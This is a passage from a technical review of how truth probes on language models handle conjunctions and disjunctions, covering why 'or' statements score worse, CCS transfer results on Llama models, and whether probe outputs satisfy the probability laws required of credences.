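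However, whether something counts as an interaction depends on which features we start from. Vicidomini's vector is an interaction if we start from truth and polarity. If we start from a and n instead, the vector is the signal for whether the city and country match, and truth is the interaction. For compounds, the truth values of the parts are the natural starting point because the truth table is defined in terms of them.

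### What researchers have measured for compounds

No one appears to have published values of the interaction contrast for "and" or "or" statements, or average scores for the four rows of the truth table. Marks and Tegmark report accuracy for each dataset, Bao and colleagues AUROC for each topic, and Poulis and colleagues AUROC for each task, and all of these figures pool the rows. Whether compounds' scores are additive is therefore an open question, although these groups already have most of the activations needed to answer it.

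Research on other kinds of combination makes it plausible that a compound's score is a sum of its parts' scores. *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017) looked for linear maps, in an earlier neural model, from the representations of two expressions to that of their conjunction or disjunction. It found a robust linear transformation for negation, and more cautiously describes the results for "and" and "or" as evidence of structure. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting the embedding of a compound word, including addition and multiplication. Ridge regression, a linear method, fitted best. But compound words have no truth tables, so this result doesn't show how a model handles "and".

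A large contrast with the right signs would show that the model had combined the parts, but not how. The model might evaluate each part and then apply the connective, or it might reach the answer some other way. Khandelwal and Pavlick found both kinds of process in their 2025 study of two-step questions. They translated the activations of Llama 3 (3B) into words at each layer and looked for the intermediate answer. When the task was to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym usually appeared first. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the model often answered correctly without any detectable trace of the director.

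Whether the intermediate answer appeared was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). It appeared less often in tasks that were better approximated by a fixed shift from the question's embedding to the answer's, and this relationship was stronger (r² = 0.65). Questions with a single input differ from compounds with two parts, but the result is a reason not to infer a model's steps from its correct answers. To show that a model judges a compound through its parts, researchers would need both the contrast and the kind of evidence that Li and colleagues sought by decoding individual conjuncts and intervening on them.

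## Why disjunctions give weaker results than conjunctions

Probes and models often do worse on disjunctions than on conjunctions. Bao and colleagues found clearly lower AUROCs for "or" on three of six topics, and three of the models that Long and colleagues tested labelled barely half of disjunctions correctly. The truth tables don't explain this difference, because under Marks and Tegmark's sampling rule, swapping true and false everywhere turns one set of compounds into the other.

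The model may misapply "or", the word may have a meaning in English that its truth table leaves out, or the probes and test sets may put disjunctions at a disadvantage.

### CCS on pairs of answers

An experiment posted on an online forum tested CCS, the method that needs no truth labels, on all three kinds of statement. It used the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024). The statements came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Each question has several correct and incorrect answers, and the experiment joined pairs of answers with "and" or "or".

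The experiment used 1,634 prompts about single answers, 1,564 about conjunctions and 1,591 about disjunctions, with about equal numbers of true and false cases. Each prompt included a few worked examples and ended in "True" or "False", which gave CCS its contrast pairs. The probes read a middle layer (layer 40 of 80 in Llama 2). The experiment compared CCS with random probes and with logistic regression probes trained on labelled statements of the same kind. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

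| Model | Probe | Single answers | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | CCS trained on single answers | 75.9 | 74.8 | 63.8 |
| Llama 2 | CCS trained on "and" | 60.5 | 61.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 2 | CCS trained on "or" | 71.9 | 67.4 | 61.5 |
| Llama 2 | Random | 60.2 | 58.4 | 56.4 |
| Llama 2 | Logistic regression | 97.9 | 97.4 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3 | CCS trained on single answers | 75.9 | 75.0 | 61.0 |
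| Llama 3 | CCS trained on "and" | 74.3 | 75.2 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3 | CCS trained on "or" | 74.1 | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3 | Random | 65.4 | 57.3 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3 | Logistic regression | 97.7 | 97.2 | 96.9 |

In Llama 2, CCS probes trained on single answers lost only about one point when applied to "and" statements, although the post's summary describes transfer between single and compound statements as unlikely in that model. The problem was training on conjunctions, which produced probes that did poorly even on conjunctions.

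The pessimism may come from a stricter comparison, which used only the questions for which a probe trained on single answers had classified every prompt correctly. In Llama 2, probes trained on "and" got every prompt right for only 36 per cent of those questions, and probes trained on "or" for 32 per cent. In Llama 3, the figures were 78 and 51 per cent.

In both models, probes trained on "or" statements did better on single answers and on "and" statements than on "or" statements. So poor transfer can't be the main reason for the weaker results on "or".

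Logistic regression shows that the activations contain enough information to label disjunctions correctly, but not that the model applied "or" correctly, because a probe trained with labels can combine the signals for the two answers itself. The probe could also have memorised some answers if the same ones appeared in training and test prompts.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Effect on AUROC |
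|---|---|---|
| The model reads "or" as "one but not both" | Disjunctions with two true parts count as false | Falls only if the test set has such disjunctions |
| The probe's cutoff doesn't suit "or" | Scores are in the right order, but some are on the wrong side of the cutoff | None |
| "Or" is odd or rare between known facts | True disjunctions score lower than other true statements | Falls if some score as low as false disjunctions |
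| The model treats "or" as "and" | Disjunctions with one true part count as false | Falls |

### "Or" as "one but not both"

When a menu offers soup or salad, "or" normally means one but not both. The forum post suggests that disjunctions did badly because this exclusive reading gets mixed up with the inclusive one, in which "A or B" is also true when both parts are true.

Models sometimes read "or" as "one or the other, but not both". Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, gave models a speaker's "or" sentence and asked whether the speaker believed that the two parts were not both true. Qwen3-8B chose "not both" in 37.4 per cent of cases when it answered without first writing out its reasoning, and in 1.0 per cent when it reasoned first. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 55.6 and 8.1 per cent. Truth probes are usually applied to a model that has not reasoned about the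 statement first, so the higher figures are the relevant ones.

The "not both" reading of "or" is also much more common in some models than in others. In a comparison without reasoning, it appeared in 74.7 per cent of cases for the base version of OLMo-3-7B, 7.1 per cent for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, and between 2 and 5 per cent for Tülu-3-8B, a further-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. If exclusive readings cause the gap between disjunctions and conjunctions, the gap should be much larger in OLMo-3 than in the other two models.

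But these figures concern what a speaker believes. A model could infer "not both" from a sentence and still count the sentence as true when both parts are true.

A stronger objection is that few disjunctions in the test sets have two true parts. In a standard balanced set, only 8.6 per cent do, so a model that always read "or" exclusively but was otherwise perfect would still reach an accuracy of 91.4 per cent and an AUROC of 0.914. In the sets that Bao and colleagues and Long and colleagues used, five of the six topics have none. Those five include all three topics where Bao and colleagues found a clear gap, so exclusive readings can't explain it.

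Exclusive readings of "or" could explain more of the gap in the forum experiment, because many TruthfulQA questions have several correct answers. If true disjunctions were equally likely to have a correct first answer only, a correct second answer only, or two correct answers, a sixth of all disjunctions would have two correct answers. If a probe matched the model's own reading 75.9 per cent of the time, and that reading were always exclusive, its measured accuracy would be about 67 per cent, still above the observed 63.8 and 61.0 per cent. For accuracy to fall to 61.0 per cent this way, 29 per cent of all disjunctions would need to have two correct answers.

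Adding "or both" to each disjunction would be a simple way to test whether exclusive readings explain the weaker results. If they do, accuracy should rise only for disjunctions with two true parts. Researchers would need to keep the rest of the wording fixed, because small changes can matter. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) compared models' naturalness judgments for different sentences with "or", and these depended largely on whether "either" was present, even where it made no difference to the meaning.

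### The cutoff and the test set

A cutoff learned from single statements could suit "and" but not "or". If a compound's score were the average of its parts' scores, compounds with one true and one false part would score halfway between true and false, at the cutoff. A slight downward shift in their scores would put all of them on the "false" side, which is correct for "and" and wrong for "or". Lowering the cutoff for "or" statements would fix this without changing the direction.

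A misplaced cutoff could just as easily favour "or", as it would for a probe that counted true parts instead of averaging them. It also can't explain the gap that Bao and colleagues found, because they measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff.

The cutoff is also an unlikely cause in the forum experiment. For each contrast pair, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and classifies the statement as true if the result exceeds 0.5. That is the same as checking whether p(x⁺) > p(x⁻). The sigmoid preserves order, so it is also the same as checking whether

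w·x⁺ > w·x⁻

The constant b cancels, and so does any shift that "or" causes equally in both versions of the prompt. A shift in only one version could still matter, but training on disjunctions should remove it, because CCS normally subtracts the average of each version before training. Probes trained on disjunctions did no better.

The test sets may account for part of the gap in AUROC. Most of the disjunctions that Bao and colleagues used have either one true part or none. Some of the false conjunctions, however, have two false parts, which makes them easy to tell from true ones. A probe that counted true parts but misjudged a fifth of all parts at random would have an AUROC of 0.78 on the conjunctions and 0.75 on these disjunctions. So a gap of a few hundredths could appear even if the model handled "and" and "or" equally well.

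### "Or" between known facts

Someone who knows that Paris is in France has little reason to say "Paris is in France or Dortmund is in Spain". The sentence is true, but it suggests that the speaker doesn't know which part is true.

Models can be sensitive to this. *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues, 2024) adapted an experiment in which a character sees three open boxes and knows that a closed fourth box has the same contents as one of them. If every open box contains a yellow ball and none contains a blue one, the closed box must contain a yellow ball. The character then says that the closed box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball. This is true, but people tend to reject it as a description, and so did Llama 2 70B, one of the two models in the forum experiment.

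The model's rates accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in people's acceptance rates, but that figure includes sentences that were plainly true or plainly false. Llama 2 70B was only 69 per cent accurate on the control sentences in that part of the study, so its agreement with people may be partly due to chance.

If truth probes pick up this oddness, true disjunctions should score too low, while conjunctions should be unaffected because asserting two known facts together is normal. Giving the speaker a reason to be unsure, such as by presenting the sentence as a half-remembered quiz answer, should then narrow the gap. However, judging whether a sentence is true is a different task from judging whether it is a good description, and nobody seems to have tested whether a truth direction responds to how good a description the sentence is.

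In the results from Bao and colleagues, three topics show a clear gap, and on all three, both halves of each disjunction are about the same subject. Their disjunctions join independent statements only for scientific facts, which is not one of those topics. This counts against the related idea that models handle "or" badly between unrelated facts because such sentences are rare in their training data, since disjunctions about a single subject should then be easier. Oddness could still explain the gap, because "Korla is in Azerbaijan or Korla is in Russia" is a strange thing to say for someone who knows where Korla is.

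### Models that treat "or" as "and"

The best evidence that models themselves misjudge disjunctions comes from research on search. *OrLog* (Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deciding whether a Wikipedia entry fits a query such as "Museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums". In the first, a model judged the entry against the whole query. In the second, the model gave a probability for each condition separately, and a program combined the probabilities according to the query's logic.

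When descriptions of the entries were available, separate judgements usually worked better. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share of queries whose top result was correct rose from 26.3 to 30.8 per cent. In both this model and Qwen2.5-7B, the improvement was negligible for queries that used only "and" and largest for simple "or" queries. Hoveyda and colleagues examined the models' answers and found that the models tended to treat "or" as "and", rejecting entries that met only one condition. They don't report how many of these errors occurred, but the pattern suggests that the models could judge the parts and had trouble combining them.

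Treating "or" as "and" would also explain the accuracies that Long and colleagues measured. On the five topics where no disjunction has two true parts, a model that made this mistake would label every disjunction false and be right half the time. On the sixth, scientific facts, it would be right about 59 per cent of the time, for an average of about 51 per cent across all six. Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen models scored between 51.5 and 55.2 per cent on disjunctions, although all three did well on conjunctions.

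But a model that gave the same answer to almost every disjunction would also score about 50 per cent. Disjunctions whose parts are both true or both false could distinguish these possibilities. A model that reads "or" as "and" should label both kinds correctly, whereas one that always answers "False" would get those with two true parts wrong, and one that always answers "True" would get those with two false parts wrong.

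Probes on such a model can be more accurate than the model's own answers. The simplified TTPD probe that Long and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 86 per cent accuracy across fourteen test sets, six of which were disjunctions. If each set counted equally, the probe must have been at least 67 per cent accurate on disjunctions, even if it was perfect on everything else. The model's own answers were 53.1 per cent accurate under the same prompt, so the probe was detecting more than the answer the model was about to give. It may have picked up the truth of the parts, which the model then failed to combine correctly.

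If the gap arises because models misjudge disjunctions, it should shrink in models that understand "or" better. In Long and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 89.9 per cent of disjunctions correctly, far more than the 8B version. The forum experiment doesn't fit this neatly. Both of its models also had 70 billion parameters, but the gap between "and" and "or" was 14 points for Llama 3 and 11 for the older Llama 2. If Llama 3 misjudged only a tenth of disjunctions, a probe that was 75.9 per cent accurate about the model's own judgements would still score about 71 per cent, ten points above the actual result. The base models in that experiment may have understood "or" less well than the instruction-tuned model that Long and colleagues tested, or exclusive readings of "or" may have added to the errors.

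## Whether probe scores for compounds can be read as credences

The sigmoid turns a probe's score into a number between 0 and 1, so an output of 0.8 looks like 80 per cent confidence. Any number in that range is a possible credence for a single statement. But the laws of probability limit how confident someone can be in "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany", given their confidence in each half. A probe's outputs for the whole and its halves may break these limits, and then they cannot all be credences.

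### What the laws of probability require

Let P(A) and P(B) be the credences in two statements. Then

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The upper limit holds because "A and B" can be true only when both A and B are. The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one part is false is at most (1 − P(A)) + (1 − P(B)), so the chance that both are true is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. The equation for "or" subtracts P(A and B) because P(A) + P(B) counts it twice. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) calls a set of credences coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them.

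Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.8 for "Dortmund is in Germany". For its scores to be coherent credences, it must give the "and" statement between 0.7 and 0.8, and the "or" statement between 0.9 and 1. If the two facts are independent, meaning that learning one would not change the credence in the other, the exact values are 0.72 and 0.98.

The truth value of an "and" or "or" statement depends only on the truth values of its parts, but the credence in it also depends on how the parts are related. For example, when two fair coins are flipped, "the first coin lands heads" and "the second coin lands heads" each have probability 0.5, and their conjunction has probability 0.25. If the second statement is instead "the first coin lands tails", it still has probability 0.5, but the conjunction has probability 0.

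In the standard datasets, the correct credence in an "or" statement also depends on how its parts are related, as well as on the credence in each part. A model might have a credence of 0.3 in "Korla is in Azerbaijan" and 0.3 in "Korla is in Russia". These can't both be true, so its credence in the "or" statement should be 0.6. For independent statements about two different cities, the same credences would give 0.51.

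To compose a credence in the whole from its parts, a model needs some information about how the parts are related, as well as a credence in each. For "and", that information is the credence in B given A, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The laws of probability permit a range of values for a conjunction, and the width of that range is the smallest of P(A), P(B), 1 − P(A) and 1 − P(B). The width is zero when either credence is 0 or 1, and greatest when both are 0.5. If a probe outputs 0.99 for each part, its score for the conjunction must be between 0.98 and 0.99 to be coherent. For well-known facts, a test of coherence is therefore hardly different from a test of accuracy. A coherence test adds information mainly for statements the model is unsure about, and the usual datasets are designed to contain few of those.

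### Why adding scores breaks the laws

A probe's score s is the log-odds of its output p, because inverting the sigmoid gives s = ln[p/(1 − p)]. If a probe outputs 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.8 for "Dortmund is in Germany", the scores are ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the score for the "and" statement were their sum, 3.58, its output would be 0.973. If it were their average, the output would be 0.857. Both outputs exceed 0.8, so the probe would assign a higher probability to the "and" statement than to "Dortmund is in Germany" alone.

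Changing the weights does not help. Suppose that the score of an "and" statement is

s = k + m·s(A) + n·s(B)

where m and n are positive and k is any constant. Keep P(B) fixed somewhere between 0 and 1. The whole gets a higher score than B as soon as

s(A) > [(1 − n)·s(B) − k] / m

The right-hand side is a fixed number, while s(A) grows without limit as P(A) approaches 1. So at some P(A) below 1, the credence in the "and" statement exceeds the credence in B. "Or" statements fail in the opposite direction, because lowering P(A) towards 0 eventually pushes the credence in the whole statement below the credence in B.

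Adding a constant k can only change how high the parts' probabilities must be before the conjunction scores above one of them. With m = n = 1, setting k to −2.64 gives the right answer for independent parts in the example, 0.72. But if P(A) rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the conjunction rises to 0.84, above the 0.8 for its second part. Real activations have a limited size, so a large enough negative k could prevent this in practice. However, a k that prevented it until P(A) reached 0.999 would give the original conjunction an output of 0.03, far below the minimum of 0.7 that its parts' probabilities allow.

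Compare the score that independent parts should produce:

s = −ln[e^(−s(A)) + e^(−s(B)) + e^(−s(A) − s(B))]

When s(A) is very high, the first and third terms vanish and s reduces to s(B). Coherence therefore requires the effect of each part's score to depend on the other part's score. If compounds' scores are weighted sums of their parts' scores, the probe's outputs cannot be credences, even if the probe ranks every compound correctly.

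The equation for "or" is a weak check by itself. The credences in "and" and "or" should add up to P(A) + P(B), which is 1.7 in the example. The table applies four rules to this example, and the last three ignore the connective.

| Rule | "And" (allowed: 0.7 to 0.8) | "Or" (allowed: 0.9 to 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.70 |
| Add the log-odds | 0.973 | 0.973 | 1.95 |
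| Average the log-odds | 0.857 | 0.857 | 1.71 |
| Average the probabilities | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.70 |

Averaging the probabilities satisfies the equation exactly but gives a value outside both allowed ranges. A researcher who checked only the equation would conclude that a probe with no information about "and" or "or" was perfectly coherent.

### Standards for calling something a belief

Coherence is one of four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief-like representations in language models. All four are matters of degree.

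| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly correct readings on topics where the model should know the answer |
| Coherence | Readings that fit the laws of probability, cover logical combinations, and survive rewording |
| Uniformity | One method of reading the representation that works across topics |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output |

They give three reasons for requiring coherence. The first is theoretical. Decision theory and formal epistemology normally define credences over all logical combinations of statements and require them to obey the laws of probability. If beliefs are to help explain why models perform so well, they should at least come close to rational ones. The second reason concerns measurement. Two wordings of the same claim should give the same reading, and a strong belief that Paris is in France should let us infer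 a strong disbelief that it is not. The third is that without coherence, we cannot tell what the model believes. If a probe reports high belief in "Seven is larger than two" and low belief in "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", we cannot take either reading at face value.

Herrmann and Levinstein would still count a representation as uniform if the truth of compounds were represented at a different layer from that of simple statements, provided that researchers had a general rule for where to look.

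One objection to demanding coherence is that models learn from incoherent text. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) accept this objection for models that have only been pre-trained, because a model that faithfully learned to predict text full of contradictions might well be incoherent. They argue that the demand does apply to models fine-tuned to be truthful, because inconsistent beliefs can't all be true.

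Even then, incoherence is hard to interpret because a fine-tuned model has also learned from contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control. They report that in related work of this kind, models' internal probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the training text was.

It may be unreasonable to expect a pre-trained model to be coherent, but calling the probe's scores credences is still misleading if the scores for "A and B" regularly exceed those for A. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people aren't perfectly coherent either, so the sensible question is how large the violations are.

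Another argument connects coherence to truth. A set of credences can be scored by adding up each one's squared distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Hofweber and colleagues cite a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that for any incoherent credences, some coherent set has a lower total whatever the facts turn out to be. For example, if the parts have credences of 0.9 and 0.8, adding their log-odds gives the conjunction 0.973, which is incoherent. The nearest coherent set keeps the 0.9 and moves both the 0.8 and the 0.973 to their midpoint, 0.886.

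| Truth of the parts | Penalty for 0.9, 0.8, 0.973 | Penalty for 0.9, 0.886, 0.886 |
|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| true, false | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| false, true | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| false, false | 2.40 | 2.38 |

The coherent set does better in every row. But the argument assumes that the numbers are estimates of the truth, which is in doubt for a probe's outputs.

Hofweber and colleagues propose computing credences from the model's answers instead. They would ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of every way of agreeing, and divide by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing. This works for any statement, including compounds, and the definition does not force the credences to be coherent. They acknowledge that the method does not work for a model that answers contrary to what it believes, and detecting such answers is a large part of why people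 want probes.

Credences read from a probe can differ greatly from credences based on the model's own answers when the statements are compounds. In the tests by Long and colleagues, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was clearly more accurate on disjunctions than the model's answers were. For many of those disjunctions, one method would give a high credence and the other a low one. Incoherence could be a reason to reject one set of credences, but if both sets were coherent, choosing between them would require evidence about which one the model uses.

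### Training probes to be coherent

Researchers could also use the laws of probability to find a probe. CCS already does this for pairs of opposite answers, by requiring the probe's outputs for the two to add up to one. Hess and Levine show how to extend the idea to any set of related statements.

They measure incoherence as the distance from a set of credences to the nearest coherent set. Distance can be defined in different ways, including by squared differences or by a version of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises the same absolute error more heavily near 0 and 1. For only a statement and its negation, the squared-difference measure is the same as the consistency penalty in CCS, up to a factor of two. For A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", the measure penalises violations of both the equation for "or" and the limits on "and", so it would detect the incoherence of the probe that averages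 probabilities.

Hess and Levine also suggest training several probes together, on different layers and wordings. They hypothesize that a model's beliefs, where it has any, come from a bundle of heuristics that sometimes conflict. Low incoherence across the probes would suggest that the model has a belief about the statements, while high incoherence could mean that it has none or that the probes picked up the wrong heuristics. They leave open how best to replace the confidence penalty in CCS when there are more than two statements.

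The forum post that tested CCS on pairs of answers proposes a simpler pair of penalties:

- for "and": [p(A and B) − p(A)·p(B)]²
- for "or": [p(A or B) − p(A) − p(B) + p(A)·p(B)]²

Both assume that the parts are independent. That is reasonable for unrelated facts about Paris and Dortmund, but the post's compounds join two answers to the same question, and such answers are often closely related. If two correct answers say the same thing in different words and the right credence in each is 0.6, their conjunction should also get 0.6, but the penalty pushes it towards 0.36. If two answers contradict each other and the right credence in each is 0.5, their conjunction should get 0, but the penalty pushes it towards 0.25. Penalising only values outside the permitted range would avoid this mistake but give a weaker training signal.

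No penalty of this kind can guarantee that the probe finds truth. For example, a probe could track what is true in a consistent story where Paris is in Italy and Dortmund is in Spain. It would obey every law of probability and still be wrong about both cities. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point with the property "true at world w", and add that even with a wider range of logical combinations, many structures would still come close to coherence.

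A probe that tracks popular belief, such as their example of what most Westerners believe, could pass every test of coherence, even on statements that most people get wrong. This would happen if the probe's output equaled the share of some population that believes a statement, and each person's beliefs were complete and logically consistent. The share who believe "A and B" would then be the share who believe both parts, which can't be larger than the share who believe either one. The equation for "or" would hold too.

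Self-consistency is still some evidence of correctness. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared models' answers to questions with and without an irrelevant sentence in front. Averaged over 16 models, the stability of an answer predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of 0.917 on arithmetic word problems, but only 0.597 on high-school statistics. Giving stable answers differs from obeying the laws of probability, but the statistics result shows that the link between consistency and truth can be weak.

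### How coherent the measured probabilities are

Early evidence comes from asking models to state probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. They asked separately for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. They then combined the answers in ways that should come to zero, such as

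P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

All four models were incoherent in the same pattern as people, though the larger model in each family deviated less from coherence. The balance of terms mattered most. Combinations with as many plus signs as minus signs tend to come out near zero, while those with an extra plus sign come out too high.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this by supposing that each judgement starts from a coherent probability and then shifts towards 0.5, as it would if the model combined limited evidence with a neutral prior. The shifts cancel in the first combination, but one is left over in the second. Someone who answered 0.5 to every question would score 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The averaging probe exposed the same weakness, which makes the familiar equation for "or" one of the easier laws to satisfy by accident.

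These are old models, and the numbers are their answers rather than readings from activations. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) read activations from 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about cities, medical treatments and word definitions. Their probe gives each statement probabilities of being true, false or neither.

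They mainly wanted to find out whether a model's belief in a statement P persists given other statements x that the model doesn't reject, so they trained a second probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P." In the logic they adopted, such a sentence has the same status as P if x is true or is neither true nor false, and counts as neither if x is false. They therefore mostly tested conditionals rather than "and" or "or" statements.

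The logic implies four limits on how the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" can fit together. For example, the conditional can't be more likely to be true than P is. Dies and colleagues found that at most 0.21 per cent of pairs satisfied all four limits in every model and topic they tested. Most violations involved the probabilities of "false" and "neither". These are often close to zero for a statement the model believes, so even a small increase breaks the limit. The conditional was more likely to be true than P in only 2 to 13 per cent of pairs.

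Exact coherence is a strict test, so Dies and colleagues also measured the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. For the median model, the typical adjustment per probability was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medical treatments and 0.062 for word definitions, which they call modest. On a similar scale, the credences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.857 from averaging log-odds are only 0.02 from coherence, and the set with 0.973 is only 0.07 away. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, since one covers three statuses per statement and the other only truth. Even so, with an average distance of 0.05, an "and" statement can still get a clearly higher probability than one of its parts.

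The choice of probe also mattered. A support vector machine gave distances similar to those of the main probe, while mass-mean probes, which are common in research on compounds, were generally less coherent. Dies and colleagues note that the mass-mean method wasn't designed to produce calibrated probabilities for three classes.

A secondary analysis comes closer to testing compounds. Dies and colleagues trained another probe on conjunctions of the form "x and P" to identify which of nine combinations of statuses the two parts had. They used its outputs to calculate the probability of P given x, then compared this with separate readings for x and P. The probabilities were again fairly close to coherent. One of the limits they checked implies that the probability of both parts being true can't exceed the probability of P alone, which is one of the two upper limits for "and".

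We still need to test whether truth probes transfer from single statements to conjunctions and disjunctions. This analysis didn't test that transfer, because the nine-way probe learned from labels for each part of a conjunction. It also didn't cover disjunctions.

When Dies and colleagues reversed the sentences to "P and x.", the estimated probabilities changed by amounts that varied with the model and the topic. Herrmann and Levinstein require the same reading in either order, so the change counts against treating the outputs as credences. It doesn't show that the model's beliefs depend on order. Dies and colleagues attribute the change to different word orders producing different activations, but they also trained a separate probe for each order, so some of it may come from the training.

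The study also offers a little evidence on whether the model uses the information the probes read. Among beliefs with nearly equal probabilities, those that the probes rated less stable changed more when a user repeatedly questioned the model's answer, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic. The confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11. Dies and colleagues didn't alter any activations, so the result shows that the probe readings correlate with the model's behaviour, but not that the model relies on the information they capture.

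### Calibration is a separate property

A probe is calibrated if its outputs match how often the statements are true, and coherent if its outputs are consistent with each other. A probe that tracks a false but consistent story is coherent but badly calibrated.

The opposite combination can easily arise from the standard balanced datasets. Suppose a probe gives a part a reading that is twice as common among true statements as among false ones. In a set of single statements, half of them true, the calibrated output for that reading is 0.67. But in Marks and Tegmark's conjunctions, 71 per cent of the parts are true, so a part with the same reading is true with probability 0.83. If both parts have that reading, the conjunction is true with probability 0.83² ≈ 0.69.

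A probe calibrated on each set would therefore output 0.67 for "Paris is in France", 0.67 for "Dortmund is in Germany", and 0.69 for both together. Each number is correct for its dataset, but a coherent believer couldn't hold all three as credences. The incoherence comes entirely from the datasets, where the parts of conjunctions are true more often than single statements are. It would appear even if the model were coherent.

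Dies and colleagues caution that calibration lets a probe's outputs be read as probabilities but doesn't show that they are the model's credences. Calibrating on balanced sets of compounds can also make the probabilities incoherent. If half the parts were true in both sets, the same readings would give 0.67 for each part and 0.44 for the conjunction, which is coherent, but only a quarter of the conjunctions would then be true, so they would no longer be balanced.
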